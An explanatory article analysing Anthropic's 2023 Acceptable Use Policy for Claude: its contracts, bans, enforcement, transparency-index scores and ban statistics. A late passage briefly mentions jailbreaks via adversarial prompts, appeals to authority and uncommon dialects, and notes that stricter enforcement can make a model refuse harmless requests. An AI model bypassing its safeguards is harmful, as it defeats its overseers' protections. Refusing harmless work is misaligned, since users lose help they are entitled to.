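# Anthropic's 2023 Acceptable Use Policy for Claude

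## What the policy was, which text applied and whom it bound

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), or AUP, set out what people and businesses could not do with Claude, the AI company's family of language models. It covered the chat website claude.ai and the API, the interface through which developers and businesses build Claude into their own products. The surviving text took effect on 15 September 2023. It lists seven categories of forbidden use for everybody, seven more for businesses alone, and some extra duties for businesses that give professional advice or run chatbots. Anthropic replaced it with a rewritten document, the *Usage Policy* (2024), on 6 June 2024.

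The AUP was a web page, and it bound customers only because they accepted terms of service that made compliance with it a condition of using Claude. Those terms changed during the period and differed between customers, so finding out which rules bound a particular user requires reading both the AUP and the terms that applied to that user.

### What counts as an acceptable use policy

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's survey of 30 developers' policies from April 2024, defines an acceptable use policy as one that "determines how a foundation model can or cannot be used". A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as Claude. Developers use these policies to restrict what users generate and the fields in which they use the model. They make the restrictions binding by writing them into the terms of service or the model's licence.

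A model card, which developers publish with each model to describe it, can be confused with the AUP because it also lists intended and out-of-scope uses. But a model card is not an enforceable contract, and terms of service generally don't refer to it. A customer who used Claude in a way its model card called out of scope was therefore ignoring advice, whereas breaking the AUP violated a condition of access.

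A model behavior policy governs the model itself, and the developer imposes it through training or through a classifier that filters the model's outputs. It usually covers much more than the rules for users do. Klyman points out, for example, that many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate something rude. Whether Claude refused or answered a request therefore did not prove whether the AUP allowed it. Anthropic did use the AUP when it tested its Claude 3 models for needless refusals, as the model card described an unsafe prompt as one that violated the AUP.

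### Version 1.4 and its missing predecessors

Anthropic's archived page gives an effective date but no version number. The number comes from a copy of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) that Thomson Reuters, the information company, published under the heading "Exhibit F". That copy has "Version 1.4" at the top, above the same effective date, and its wording matches the archived page apart from some punctuation in the headings.

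Version 1.4 was not the first version of the policy. Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), which took effect on 6 September 2023, nine days before version 1.4, already contain links to an acceptable use policy. The version number also suggests that there were earlier versions, but it would be weak evidence alone because a company can start numbering at any point.

No copy of any version before 1.4 has surfaced in public. The archived page doesn't link to an earlier version, although the page for the June 2024 policy does. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, a collection that tracks changes in the terms of AI services, starts on 26 September 2023, eleven days too late to capture the earlier text. The public record therefore doesn't show what changed with version 1.4, or which rules applied to someone who used Claude in August 2023.

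The evidence is better for the months that follow. No intermediate version between September 2023 and June 2024 has surfaced either, but Anthropic archived successive versions of its other terms from the same months, so the absence is some evidence that none existed. Most likely, one text stood for nearly nine months, though a small edit under an unchanged date would have left no trace on the page.

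### How the policy became binding

The September 2023 terms required anyone using Anthropic's services to comply with the terms, the AUP and the law. Using the services counted as agreement, and anyone who objected to the AUP was not allowed to use them. The terms covered both the website and the API, and a person could accept them on behalf of a company.

They also barred Anthropic from training its models on users' prompts and outputs unless these were public, with two exceptions. The first was feedback that users sent in. The second was material flagged for trust and safety review, which Anthropic could use to better detect violations and enforce the AUP, including by training models for its trust and safety team. This exception applied whether or not anyone had established that the user broke a rule, so Anthropic could train those models on conversations that a filter had flagged by mistake.

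### Commercial terms and consumer terms

Anthropic introduced a separate contract for businesses at the turn of the year, and the law firm Proskauer dates the announcement to 19 December 2023. Anthropic said the new contract replaced its "services agreement", its earlier contract with business customers. Law Insider's *Common Contracts*, an online collection, lists an example of the earlier agreement from October 2023.

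Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) makes the AUP part of the contract by reference and allows Anthropic to update it. The business must use "reasonable efforts" to make its own customers and end users comply, and must cooperate when Anthropic reasonably asks for information, including to verify who the business is and what it is doing. Anthropic had written that the policy applied to anyone who used its tools and services, but someone typing into a shop's Claude-based chatbot need not have accepted any of Anthropic's terms. The policy reached that person through the shop, which had accepted the terms and was responsible for keeping its users within the rules.

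Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) followed for individuals on 3 February 2024. It made the AUP part of the contract, whereas the September terms had made compliance with the AUP a condition of use. This probably changed little in practice.

Which of the two contracts applied depended on the product as well as the customer. The consumer terms covered claude.ai and Claude Pro, the paid subscription, even when the user was a company. An API key came under the consumer terms if an individual held it for personal purposes and under the commercial terms if an organization held it. In March 2024, a law firm could therefore have had one contract for the API key behind its document-search tool and another for the associate who pasted a clause into claude.ai. On 1 May 2024, Anthropic extended the commercial terms to its Team and enterprise tools without changing the AUP clause.

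Both contracts pointed to the same AUP, so the bans were the same. What differed was the treatment of a customer who came under suspicion:

- **Training on flagged material.** The exception for flagged conversations survived in the consumer terms. The commercial terms have no such exception: Anthropic could not train models on what businesses put into, or got out of, its paid services.
- **Losing access.** Anthropic could suspend or terminate a consumer's access without notice if it believed that the person had breached the terms, and a subscriber who lost access for a violation got no refund. For a business, Anthropic needed a reasonable belief before suspending. It had to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore service once the customer had fixed the problem. Termination for a material breach took 30 days' notice, with a chance to put things right.
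- **Claims by outsiders.** If a third party sued Anthropic over a use that violated the AUP, the business had to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, and the contract's general cap on liability did not apply. Consumers also promised to cover Anthropic's losses from their breaches.

The last item is easy to overlook, but it may have been the most expensive consequence for a company with many end users.

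### Customers of cloud providers and resellers

Many businesses used Claude through another company's platform. The 2023 AUP does not mention them, and in 2023 and early 2024 it applied to them through contracts. A later version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* expressly includes customers of cloud providers and authorized resellers.

The AUP also bound customers who used Claude through Vertex AI, Google's platform for building with AI models. These customers paid Google but had a direct agreement with Anthropic. In its terms for them, dated 19 March 2024, Anthropic (2024) used the same AUP clause as in its own commercial terms, including the customer's duty to make reasonable efforts over end users. The rules were therefore as strict as for direct customers, but Anthropic had much less information with which to notice a breach. It had no access to the customer's prompts or outputs. It received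 usage data for monitoring compliance, and the only example in the terms is notifications about the volume of use. Such data might reveal a spam operation but would be unlikely to reveal a bank that let Claude decide on loans. Anthropic did not cut off access itself but could require Google to do so.

Amazon Bedrock, the equivalent platform at Amazon Web Services (AWS), had its own agreement by the autumn of 2023, which Anthropic (2023) last modified on 3 October. New commercial terms replaced it on 2 January 2024. A copy of the Bedrock terms from September 2024, after the AUP's period, shows much the same arrangement, in which AWS suspends customers if Anthropic demands it. Anthropic (2024) also mentions notifications in those terms for when someone submits harmful content, which are a more useful signal than volume. It is unclear whether Anthropic already received these notifications in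 January 2024.

A company that builds on or resells Claude can also pass the rules on by attaching them to a larger contract, as the Thomson Reuters copy, labeled "Exhibit F," illustrates. Klyman found it unclear how much developers' policies change when they pass through partnership agreements, but in this one case the policy did not change.

A contract that refers to "the AUP, as updated" automatically incorporates each new version, but one with a copy of version 1.4 attached may not. Unless the larger agreement provided for updates, a customer whose contract included that copy could argue that the September 2023 text still governed after 6 June 2024.

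The published AUP is best understood as the default, because Anthropic's commercial terms allow amendments that both sides sign. Klyman warns that companies in restricted industries may privately negotiate more permissive contracts, leaving regulators and the public with a wrong idea of how a model is being used.

### Sanctions and requests in the policy itself

Under the AUP, Anthropic could respond to a violation it discovered by issuing a warning that asked for a change in behavior, adjusting the safety settings of the user's "in-product experience", or suspending access. The AUP set no order of escalation and tied no particular sanction to any particular ban, so a first offence could bring a warning or a suspension. It did not list permanent termination, but under the September 2023 terms any breach automatically ended the whole agreement without notice.

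In the AUP, Anthropic also asked users to verify Claude's responses independently, since generative models can produce false, harmful or biased information. It asked them to report inaccurate, biased or harmful responses to its user-safety email address, where they could also ask whether a use was allowed. The commercial terms made part of this request mandatory for businesses, which had to judge whether outputs suited their purpose before using or sharing them, and had to tell their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

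### Finding the text for a given customer and date

The contract depends on how the customer reached Claude.

| Route to Claude | Contract, with its starting date |
|---|---|
| claude.ai or Claude Pro | Terms of Service, 6 September 2023; Consumer Terms, 3 February 2024 |
| API, as an individual | The same as for claude.ai |
| API, as a business | Services agreement or Terms of Service in 2023; Commercial Terms, 1 January 2024 |
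| Team and enterprise tools | Commercial Terms, 1 May 2024 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Bedrock services agreement in 2023; Bedrock commercial terms, 2 January 2024 |
| Google Vertex AI | Vertex commercial terms, version of 19 March 2024 |
| Reseller | The reseller's own contract and its exhibits |

1. Start with the date of the use. From 15 September 2023 to 5 June 2024 the presumption is version 1.4, and from 6 June 2024 it is the Usage Policy. For anything earlier there is no public text, and only the customer's own records can help.
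2. Find the contract in the table and read its AUP clause. If the clause refers to the AUP as Anthropic updates it, the presumption holds. If the contract has a copy attached, that copy governs until the contract provides otherwise.
3. Look for a signed amendment or a separate agreement, which can override the published text.
4. Near a changeover, check the notice period. Changes to the commercial terms take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them or gives notice, and those terms define themselves as including the AUP. A business could argue that a new AUP needed the same 30 days, although the AUP clause has no waiting period of its own.

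Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) for customers of its Irish company, effective 13 May 2024, already used the name "Usage Policy" 24 days before the rewritten policy took effect. In those weeks the name most probably referred to the old text, since the rewrite has its own effective date, but a customer in a dispute would want a saved copy of the policy page.

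## Deciding whether a use was allowed under the 2023 text

Deciding whether version 1.4 allowed a use means checking it against the bans for everyone and, if the user was a business, the business bans. A business that passed both checks may still have had to meet the extra requirements for professional advice and chatbots.

Anthropic did not define "business". But one of the business bans has exceptions for US law enforcement organizations, which would be pointless if a police force didn't count as a business. The word is therefore best read as meaning any organization, including an army or a charity.

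### The seven categories for everyone

1. Abusive or fraudulent content: spam, scams, phishing, malware, breaking into computer systems, violating privacy rights, misusing confidential or personal information, interfering with Anthropic's services, and training an AI model on Claude's prompts and results.
2. Child sexual exploitation or abuse content. This is the only category in which Anthropic promised to report content to the authorities where appropriate.
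3. Deceptive or misleading content: passing Claude's output off as a human's, disinformation campaigns, tracking people without their consent, fake reviews, pyramid schemes, multi-level marketing and plagiarism.
4. Illegal or highly regulated goods or services: any illegal activity, instructions for crimes, illegal substances, human trafficking, prostitution, weapons, and gambling or betting on sports.
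5. Psychologically or emotionally harmful content: self-harm, bullying and harassment.
6. Sexually explicit content: pornography and erotic chats.
7. Violent, hateful or threatening content: threats, incitement, terrorism, instructions for violent acts, hate speech and harmful discrimination.

Anthropic banned any use of Claude "in connection with" the things listed in the policy, whether or not Claude generated the offending content. Someone who had Claude sort a list of phone numbers for a scam would have broken the policy, even if the list itself was harmless. The items under most headings were only examples, introduced with "This includes", so a use could fall under a heading without matching any of them.

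Some of the wording covered ordinary activity. The ban on training covered any AI model, so a shop that trained its own small spam filter on Claude's labels was in breach. The ban on compromising security didn't mention the owner's permission, so a security firm hired to break into a client's network had no exception to rely on. Read literally, "presenting results as human-generated" included signing an office email that Claude had drafted. Anthropic can hardly have meant that. The rest of the clause is about convincing people that they are communicating with a person, which suggests that the target was bots.

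Klyman objects that policies like this make no exceptions for contexts in which forbidden content does good. One of his examples is harm reduction for drug users. Anthropic's clause covered instructions for making or trading illegal substances, so advice on safer use seems to fall outside it, but the ban on "any illegal activity" might still apply.

### Weapons

Anthropic banned the use of Claude to design, market or "utilize" weapons, or to help distribute them. It applied the same ban to explosives, to dangerous materials and to "other systems designed to cause harm" to people or kill them. The ban made no exception for licensed manufacturers or governments, and its placement under "highly regulated" goods suggests that Anthropic meant it to cover legal trade too. A gun shop that asked Claude to write an advertisement for its guns would therefore have broken the policy.

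The list of verbs omits manufacture and repair. A factory that used Claude to schedule a rifle production line could argue that it was neither designing nor distributing anything, although the phrase "in connection with" weakens that argument. Anthropic added production and modification in June 2024.

It is also unclear whether the weapon had to be meant for use against people. The word "other" suggests that everything on the list was designed to harm people, which would leave out a hunting rifle. But a hunter who asked Claude how to shoot a deer might have broken the separate ban on instructions for violent acts, which covered animals.

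### The seven further bans for businesses

| Ban | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Political campaigning or lobbying | Targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums; political advocacy |
| Covert tracking, targeting or surveillance | Gathering information on a person or group to track, target or identify them |
| Social scoring | Rating people on their trustworthiness or social behavior |
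| Criminal justice decisions | Eligibility for parole; sentencing |
| Automated financing decisions | Individuals' creditworthiness and eligibility for financial products |
| Automated employment and housing decisions | Employability and other job decisions; leases and home loans |
| Law enforcement | Any application, with exceptions for US agencies |

The policy could allow a person to do something and forbid an organization from doing the same thing. A volunteer could draft a leaflet for a candidate on claude.ai without breaking any of these bans, but a party that drafted the same leaflet for a targeted campaign would break at least one.

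The word "automated" limits the bans on financing, employment and housing decisions, so a business could use Claude to inform a person who then made the decision. The ban on criminal justice decisions has no such limit, so it also covered a judge who read Claude's recommendation before choosing a sentence.

The social scoring clause is harder to apply. An online marketplace that had Claude rate its sellers' reliability was assessing their trustworthiness, and the clause does not distinguish this from the scoring a government might do.

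### Military use

The 2023 AUP had no general ban on military use and did not contain the words "military" or "warfare". Its one expressly military term, "battlefield management applications", was an example in the ban on tracking people, which was listed among the prohibited business uses. Otherwise, armies mostly faced the same bans as everyone else, such as those on designing weapons and planning violence. The violence ban made no exception for lawful force, so planning an infantry assault most likely broke it. An army could use Claude for payroll or translation, as anyone else could.

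Even researchers who had read the policy overstated what it prohibited. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which Claude 2 and four other models played nations and could choose actions as extreme as nuclear attack. The paper states that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta categorically prohibit military applications. The policy excerpts in its appendix support this for OpenAI and Meta, whose policies both named the military and warfare. The Anthropic clauses reproduced there cover violence, deception, weapons and crime, but none bans military use as such.

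Rivera and colleagues also judged that their own wargame broke none of the three policies, mainly because nobody had deployed it in the real world. Anthropic's text has no exception for research, but a simulated nuclear strike hardly counts as using a weapon. The team also had access to the models through research programs that OpenAI and Anthropic had approved.

OpenAI took a different approach. Its *Usage policies* (2023) banned activity with a high risk of physical harm. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), the examples under that heading included "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024. OpenAI rewrote the page that day without announcing the change. The new text prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The changelog in OpenAI's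 *Usage Policies* (2025) describes the January rewrite as clearer and more specific to each service, and does not mention the military.

OpenAI later explained that it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by the news site Verdict that it had been unclear whether OpenAI's old ban on "military" use allowed such work. Anthropic's text did not raise that problem, because securing software was not a forbidden purpose and the Pentagon's funding made no difference.

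After January 2024, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies were much closer. Both banned weapons, and neither had a general ban on military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new wording left room to support military operations short of weapons development. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command and control systems around it. Anthropic's policy partly met that objection because it covered battlefield management software, which is a form of command and control.

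### Surveillance

Two bans on tracking people overlapped. The ban that applied to everyone covered targeting or tracking a person's location, behavior or communication without consent. The ban that applied to businesses covered groups as well as individuals and did not mention consent. Its examples were facial recognition, covert tracking, predictive policing and battlefield management.

The heading of the business ban covers only "covertly" tracking, targeting or surveilling people, but the clause beneath it doesn't require secrecy. A bank that checked a new customer's identity fit the clause, because it was gathering information on an individual in order to report on who they were. The bank was probably safe, though, because the customer knew about the check and the heading therefore didn't cover it. A shop that put up signs about its facial recognition cameras was in a weaker position,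 because Anthropic had named facial recognition without qualification.

### Law enforcement and its exceptions

Anthropic banned "any law enforcement application" but permitted two kinds of use by US law enforcement organizations. The first was back-office work, including call center support, document summarization and accounting. The second was analyzing data to find missing persons "and other applications", as long as these did not violate or impair anyone's liberty, civil liberties or human rights.

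The phrase "and other applications" is better read as meaning work similar to finding missing persons, such as identifying disaster victims. A police department could also take it to mean anything that left people's rights intact, but the exception would then permit much of what the ban prohibited. Anthropic would also have had little reason to list back-office uses separately if a general permission already covered them. In June 2024 Anthropic changed the phrase to "other related applications", which supports the narrower reading, although a later edit cannot settle what the earlier text allowed. Even the broad reading would have excluded much detective work, since the search for a suspect usually aims at an arrest, which impairs liberty.

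The exception also conflicts with the bans on tracking. A missing person has not consented to being found, and the general ban on tracking a person's location without consent has no exception for the police. The more specific exception has to prevail, or it would permit nothing. It is less clear whether the exception also allowed facial recognition in the search.

Anthropic did not say which bodies counted as law enforcement, so customs services and tax investigators could not tell whether they qualified. It acknowledged in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that similar exceptions in a later version had "occasionally made it difficult to understand which use cases were permitted".

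### Duties on permitted business uses

A business that used Claude to help give legal, medical or financial advice to consumers had to have a qualified professional in the field review any content before it reached the consumer, a requirement known as human-in-the-loop. The business also had to tell customers that it was using Anthropic's services to inform its decisions or recommendations.

The review requirement effectively ruled out a medical chatbot that answered patients live, since a clinician would have had to approve each reply. It didn't apply to advice for companies, because the clause covered only consumers. Anthropic didn't define "advice", so it is unclear whether a financial adviser had to review a chatbot's explanation of what an index fund is.

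A business also had to tell outside customers or users who interacted directly with Claude that they were dealing with an AI. It did not have to tell its own staff this when they used an internal help desk, but it still could not present the help desk as human, because the ban on impersonation applied to everyone.

OpenAI had similar rules in 2023. It required a qualified person to review legal and financial advice, but only if the advice was tailored to the customer. Its rule on medicine was stricter. It banned telling people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one, with no exception for professional review.

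### Five invented cases

*Designing a weapon part.* An engineer at a licensed arms company asks Claude to make the bolt of an army rifle lighter. This broke the weapons ban despite the company's licence, because designing the bolt is part of designing the rifle, even though the bolt alone is not a weapon. The answer would be less clear for a bearing that the company sells to makers of both tractors and missile launchers, since Anthropic did not specify how closely a part had to be tied to a weapon.

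*Summarizing an army's personnel records.* An army has Claude summarize its soldiers' service records for the human resources office. Anthropic allowed this. The records are confidential, but an employer's routine use of its own files is not an obvious misuse. Letting Claude decide promotions automatically would break the ban on automated employment decisions. The army would have had a much weaker case under OpenAI's 2023 policy, which The Intercept read as seemingly ruling out any official military use.

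A defense contractor would have broken the business ban by building a tool in which Claude read drone reports and updated a map of enemy positions, because this is battlefield management and involves gathering information on groups to track them. If the contractor also used the map to direct artillery fire, it would have been using Claude to "utilize" weapons. The business ban would not have applied to a private individual who located soldiers from their social media posts, but that person would have broken the ban on tracking people without consent, which applied to everyone.

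A version that tracked only the army's own fuel supplies is harder to judge. Many officers would call it battlefield management, but it collects nothing about people. The policy listed battlefield management as an example of tracking people, so it probably allowed the fuel tool, though a careful contractor would have emailed Anthropic to ask.

The 2023 policy did not allow a police force outside the US, such as Norway's, to use Claude to summarize internal reports. The law enforcement ban covered this task even if summarizing a report doesn't seem like law enforcement, because Anthropic listed document summarization as an exception, which would have been unnecessary if the ban didn't apply. The exception covered only US organizations, such as a sheriff's office in Texas.

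A bank that had Claude read personal loan applications and send out refusals without anyone checking them broke the ban on automated financing decisions. Automatic approvals would have broken it too. If a loan officer read Claude's summary and made the decision, the bank complied. It probably didn't have to provide professional review or disclosure either, because deciding on a loan is not giving financial advice. Anthropic did not say how much human attention stopped a decision from being automated, so it is unclear whether a bank complied if its loan officer accepted hundreds of Claude's recommendations a day with barely a glance. The ban covered only individuals, so it did not apply to loans to companies.

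### Which bans were unusual

Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers, including Anthropic, and sorted their bans into 127 categories. Anthropic's policy included 69 of them, the most of any developer, followed by Cohere's and OpenAI's with 46 each. The count reflects how detailed a policy's list is more than how strict the policy is, because Klyman credited a developer with a category only if its policy used nearly identical wording. All 30 developers also banned unlawful content, which covers many things their policies don't list.

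Anthropic banned disinformation and harassment, as did most of the other developers (26 had each ban). Only seven developers explicitly banned weapons-related content: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). Nine banned political content such as campaigning or lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Eight restricted medical advice, and five, including Anthropic, restricted legal and financial advice. Six banned training other models on their outputs, and another 16 banned using their models to build a competing service.

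Klyman's chart shows seven developers with surveillance bans, and his text names five of them: AI2, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. AI2 singled out "military surveillance". Google's ban on tracking or monitoring people without their consent resembles the one Anthropic applied to everyone. Detailed surveillance rules remained uncommon. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' terms, singles out Anthropic and OpenAI for their extensive restrictions on criminal justice and surveillance uses.

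Amazon Web Services offered models from Anthropic and six other developers in Klyman's survey. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories, so a company that switched to Claude from one of their models had to check its uses again.

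## Judging how openly the policy was enforced

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often it enforced the 2023 AUP, because its published enforcement figures begin in July 2024, a few weeks after the Usage Policy replaced the AUP. Outsiders can only judge how much Anthropic disclosed about its enforcement. The most detailed attempt to measure this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a scorecard by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton.

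### How the index scores a usage policy

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, October 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions called indicators, each worth one point. It assessed one flagship model per developer, which for Anthropic was Claude 2, using only information the developer had made public. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed about 85% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

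Five of the indicators concern the usage policy.

| Indicator | What earned the point | Claude 2 | Developers with the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited users | A clear description of who can use the model, for example by country or industry | 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | At least two of these three lists | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| Enforcement | Most of the following: how the developer identifies prohibited users and uses, what steps it takes, and how it carries them out | 1 | 3 of 10 |
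| Justification for enforcement | A statement on whether the developer tells users why it penalized them | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| Appeals | A way to appeal | 0 | 2 of 10 |

Developers earned these points for disclosure, so a strict policy scored no higher than a lax one. A developer that announced it never enforced its policy would have earned the points for both enforcement and justification. Google made a similar disclosure in 2024, according to Klyman, when it said it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Only the appeals point required a developer to offer its users something.

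### Claude 2's result in October 2023

Claude 2 got three of the five points, or 60%, against an average of 44%. Anthropic had told users what it might do to them if they broke the rules, but not whether they would learn the reason or could object. GPT-4 had the highest score, with four points, because OpenAI had also disclosed a way to appeal. Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, also got three points. It had disclosed how it justified penalties and heard appeals, but not how it enforced its policy.

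Anthropic was one of eight companies that contested some of their scores before publication. The correspondence is private, so it is unclear whether Anthropic disputed the two missing points.

On model behavior policy, the rules for Claude itself, Anthropic got two of three points (67%), against an average of 23%. It had disclosed what Claude was and wasn't allowed to do, and how Claude should respond when a user broke the usage policy. OpenAI was the only other developer to disclose how its model should respond to violations. Anthropic didn't get the third point because it hadn't explained how it enforced the rules on Claude.

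Claude 2 scored 36 out of 100, as Fortune (2023) also reported, one point below the average. It earned 5 of 32 points for the data, labor and computing power behind the model, 15 of 33 for the model itself, and 16 of 35 for its distribution and use. Anthropic was therefore more open about its usage policy than about most other things. It missed the point for telling users that they were dealing with an AI. The AUP required businesses to tell their customers this, but Bommasani and colleagues found that Anthropic's own chat page had only the words "Message Claude".

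These scores may describe version 1.4 of the AUP or its missing predecessor. The researchers used information available as of 15 September 2023, the day version 1.4 took effect, and their paper doesn't name a version. The difference hardly matters for the point on permitted and prohibited uses, which every developer earned, but it could matter for the enforcement point, because nobody can now check whether the earlier text listed the same sanctions.

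### Was one sentence on sanctions enough?

The enforcement point is the most doubtful of the three Claude 2 received. The AUP described enforcement in one sentence, which listed a warning, a change to safety settings and suspension. The index's rule required "a reasonable best-effort attempt" to provide most of four things: how the developer spots prohibited users, how it spots prohibited uses, what steps it then takes, and what procedures it follows in taking them. Anthropic's sentence covered only the steps. A customer could not learn from it how Anthropic found violations, who reviewed them or how many it took to lose access.

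The researchers could also draw on Anthropic's other public documents. The September 2023 terms mentioned conversations flagged for trust and safety review, which implies some kind of monitoring. But a separate indicator covered whether the developer had disclosed a mechanism for tracking how people used the model, and Claude 2 got no point for it, while OpenAI, Google, Cohere, AI21 Labs and Inflection did. If Anthropic had not disclosed how it monitored use, it seems unlikely that it had disclosed most of its enforcement process.

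The rule's only example of an insufficient disclosure is a single line reserving the developer's right to terminate accounts. Anthropic's sentence was more informative because it included milder sanctions, so awarding the point was defensible, but generous. Without it, Claude 2 would have scored two out of five, slightly below the average.

### Claude 3's result in May 2024

The second edition used the same 100 indicators but gathered evidence differently. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2024) asked 19 companies to report on their own practices, and 14 agreed. Companies could now earn points by disclosing information they had never published, and on average each disclosed enough to satisfy 17 indicators.

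Claude 3 got all five usage policy points. It kept the enforcement point because of the same sentence in the AUP. It gained the points for justification and appeals because Anthropic told the researchers about four practices: a restricted mode for some users, notices to banned users, warnings to paying customers, and appeals. The restricted mode was presumably the change to safety settings that the AUP mentioned.

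The rise from three points to five therefore does not show that Anthropic had begun to treat users more fairly, since it may have been hearing appeals all along without saying so. The AUP had most likely not changed either. A customer who read only the policy in May 2024 would still not have learned that an appeal was possible.

Claude 3's total was 51 of 100, up from Claude 2's 36. Other developers improved more, and the average rose from 37 to 58.

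### Klyman's criticism of opaque enforcement

Klyman argues that the public knows too little about enforcement to tell whether these policies limit dangerous uses at all. A company can publish a policy without investing anything in enforcement, and he suspects that some do so for public relations. He contrasts AI developers with social media companies, which regularly publish reports on how they enforce their rules.

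Klyman was also an author of the index, so his criticism and its scores are not independent evidence. In an April 2024 post, he wrote that only two of ten developers gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, which went slightly beyond what the index had measured. The index had recorded how many developers disclosed their practice. A company could have explained its bans to users without announcing that it did so, and Anthropic may have done this.

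The May 2024 reports weakened the criticism somewhat. Klyman counts 10 of the 14 developers as disclosing some detail about enforcement, 8 as disclosing whether users could appeal and 7 as disclosing whether they gave reasons. Anthropic disclosed all three. But none of the five usage policy indicators measured how often a developer enforced its policy, so a company could score five of five without having banned anyone. Klyman's criticism of Anthropic on that point remained correct for as long as the AUP was in force.

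More disclosure would not have stopped determined users from getting around the safeguards, a practical problem that Klyman raises. Researchers have bypassed safety filters with adversarial prompts, and even with appeals to authority or uncommon dialects. Klyman concludes that developers who keep their models on their own servers, as Anthropic does, probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases. Stricter enforcement also requires the developer to watch its users more closely, and may make its model refuse more harmless requests.

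Klyman concedes that a policy can work without much enforcement, because companies avoid legal risk and most users don't want to generate prohibited content. This is plausible for Anthropic's business bans. A bank that let Claude refuse loans risked losing access and having to pay Anthropic's legal costs if someone sued, whether or not Anthropic was monitoring its use. It is less plausible for scammers with throwaway accounts, who didn't have to worry about either risk.

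### The objection from safety researchers

Enforcement can also stop people from doing useful work. Researchers who look for flaws in a model, known as red teaming, often have to request content that its developer prohibits. A researcher testing whether Claude would write malware, for example, had to ask it for malware, which broke the AUP. The policy made no exception for research, so the researcher could lose access for discovering a problem.

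Klyman reports that Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined seven major developers with acceptable use policies and found that none had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. They argued that such policies discourage independent safety work. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a promise that companies will not punish good-faith research.

A developer can reply that an exemption for researchers would be easy to abuse, since anyone asking for malware could claim to be one. It can instead approve researchers one by one, as Anthropic did for the team that ran the wargame with Claude 2. But this lets the developer choose who may look for faults in its product.

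Anthropic does not appear to have answered the objection directly. Its closest response is its responsible disclosure policy, which Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes for the index's 2025 edition. There Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and report vulnerabilities in good faith, though Anthropic decides what counts as good faith "in our sole determination". The policy also excludes "model testing and content issues", so it did not cover a researcher who got Claude to produce malware. Anthropic still earned the safe harbor point, because developers could also earn it by making clear that they offered no such protection.

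Anthropic also runs a bug bounty program that pays outsiders to find flaws in its safeguards. The program lets some researchers attack Claude with permission, but Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic no point for it because its terms are not public.

### Enforcement in the 2025 index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the indicators, dropping the separate ones for justification and appeals. It also added one on how often the developer enforces its policy, which addressed the main gap in the earlier editions. Because of these changes, its results are not directly comparable with Claude 3's earlier score of five out of five.

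Anthropic got the new point for enforcement frequency, for which Stanford CRFM cited 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals, 1,000 of them successful. It also got a point for its enforcement process. One line about terminating accounts was still not enough to earn that point, but by then Anthropic had given the researchers more information, including a statement that its staff monitored use to detect violations.

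Anthropic did not submit its own report this time, so the researchers compiled one. Anthropic's total score fell five points from 2024, much less than the average, which fell from 58 to 40. It missed a point on misuse incidents because, although it publishes reports on malicious uses of Claude, it had not disclosed a policy on when it would make such incidents public.

### What Anthropic's own figures show

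Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures every six months on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. The earliest figures, from Anthropic (2025), cover the second half of 2024. The index used figures from an August 2025 update. Anthropic (2026) added figures for the second half of 2025 in January and the most recent figures in July.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
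|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These numbers rule out the suspicion that Anthropic's current policy exists only for show, but they reveal much less about which rules Anthropic enforces. Its 2026 updates list breaches of the Usage Policy, the terms of service and the rules on supported countries as grounds for action, but don't separate them in the total. Someone who signed up from an unsupported country and someone who used Claude to run a scam could each count as one banned account. Anthropic also doesn't explain why bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. It may have caught more misuse, or a few operators may have opened huge numbers of accounts.

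Social media companies usually publish more detail. According to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), these companies typically show removals over time by type of violation and by country. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, 19 platforms also reported their error rates and how long they typically took to act. Anthropic now publishes reports under the same law, but only for certain features of claude.ai.

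The exception is child sexual abuse material, the only category of content that Anthropic said in the 2023 AUP it would report to the authorities. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. In 12,614 of them, the material matched a database of known files. A classifier found previously unknown material in another 2,018.

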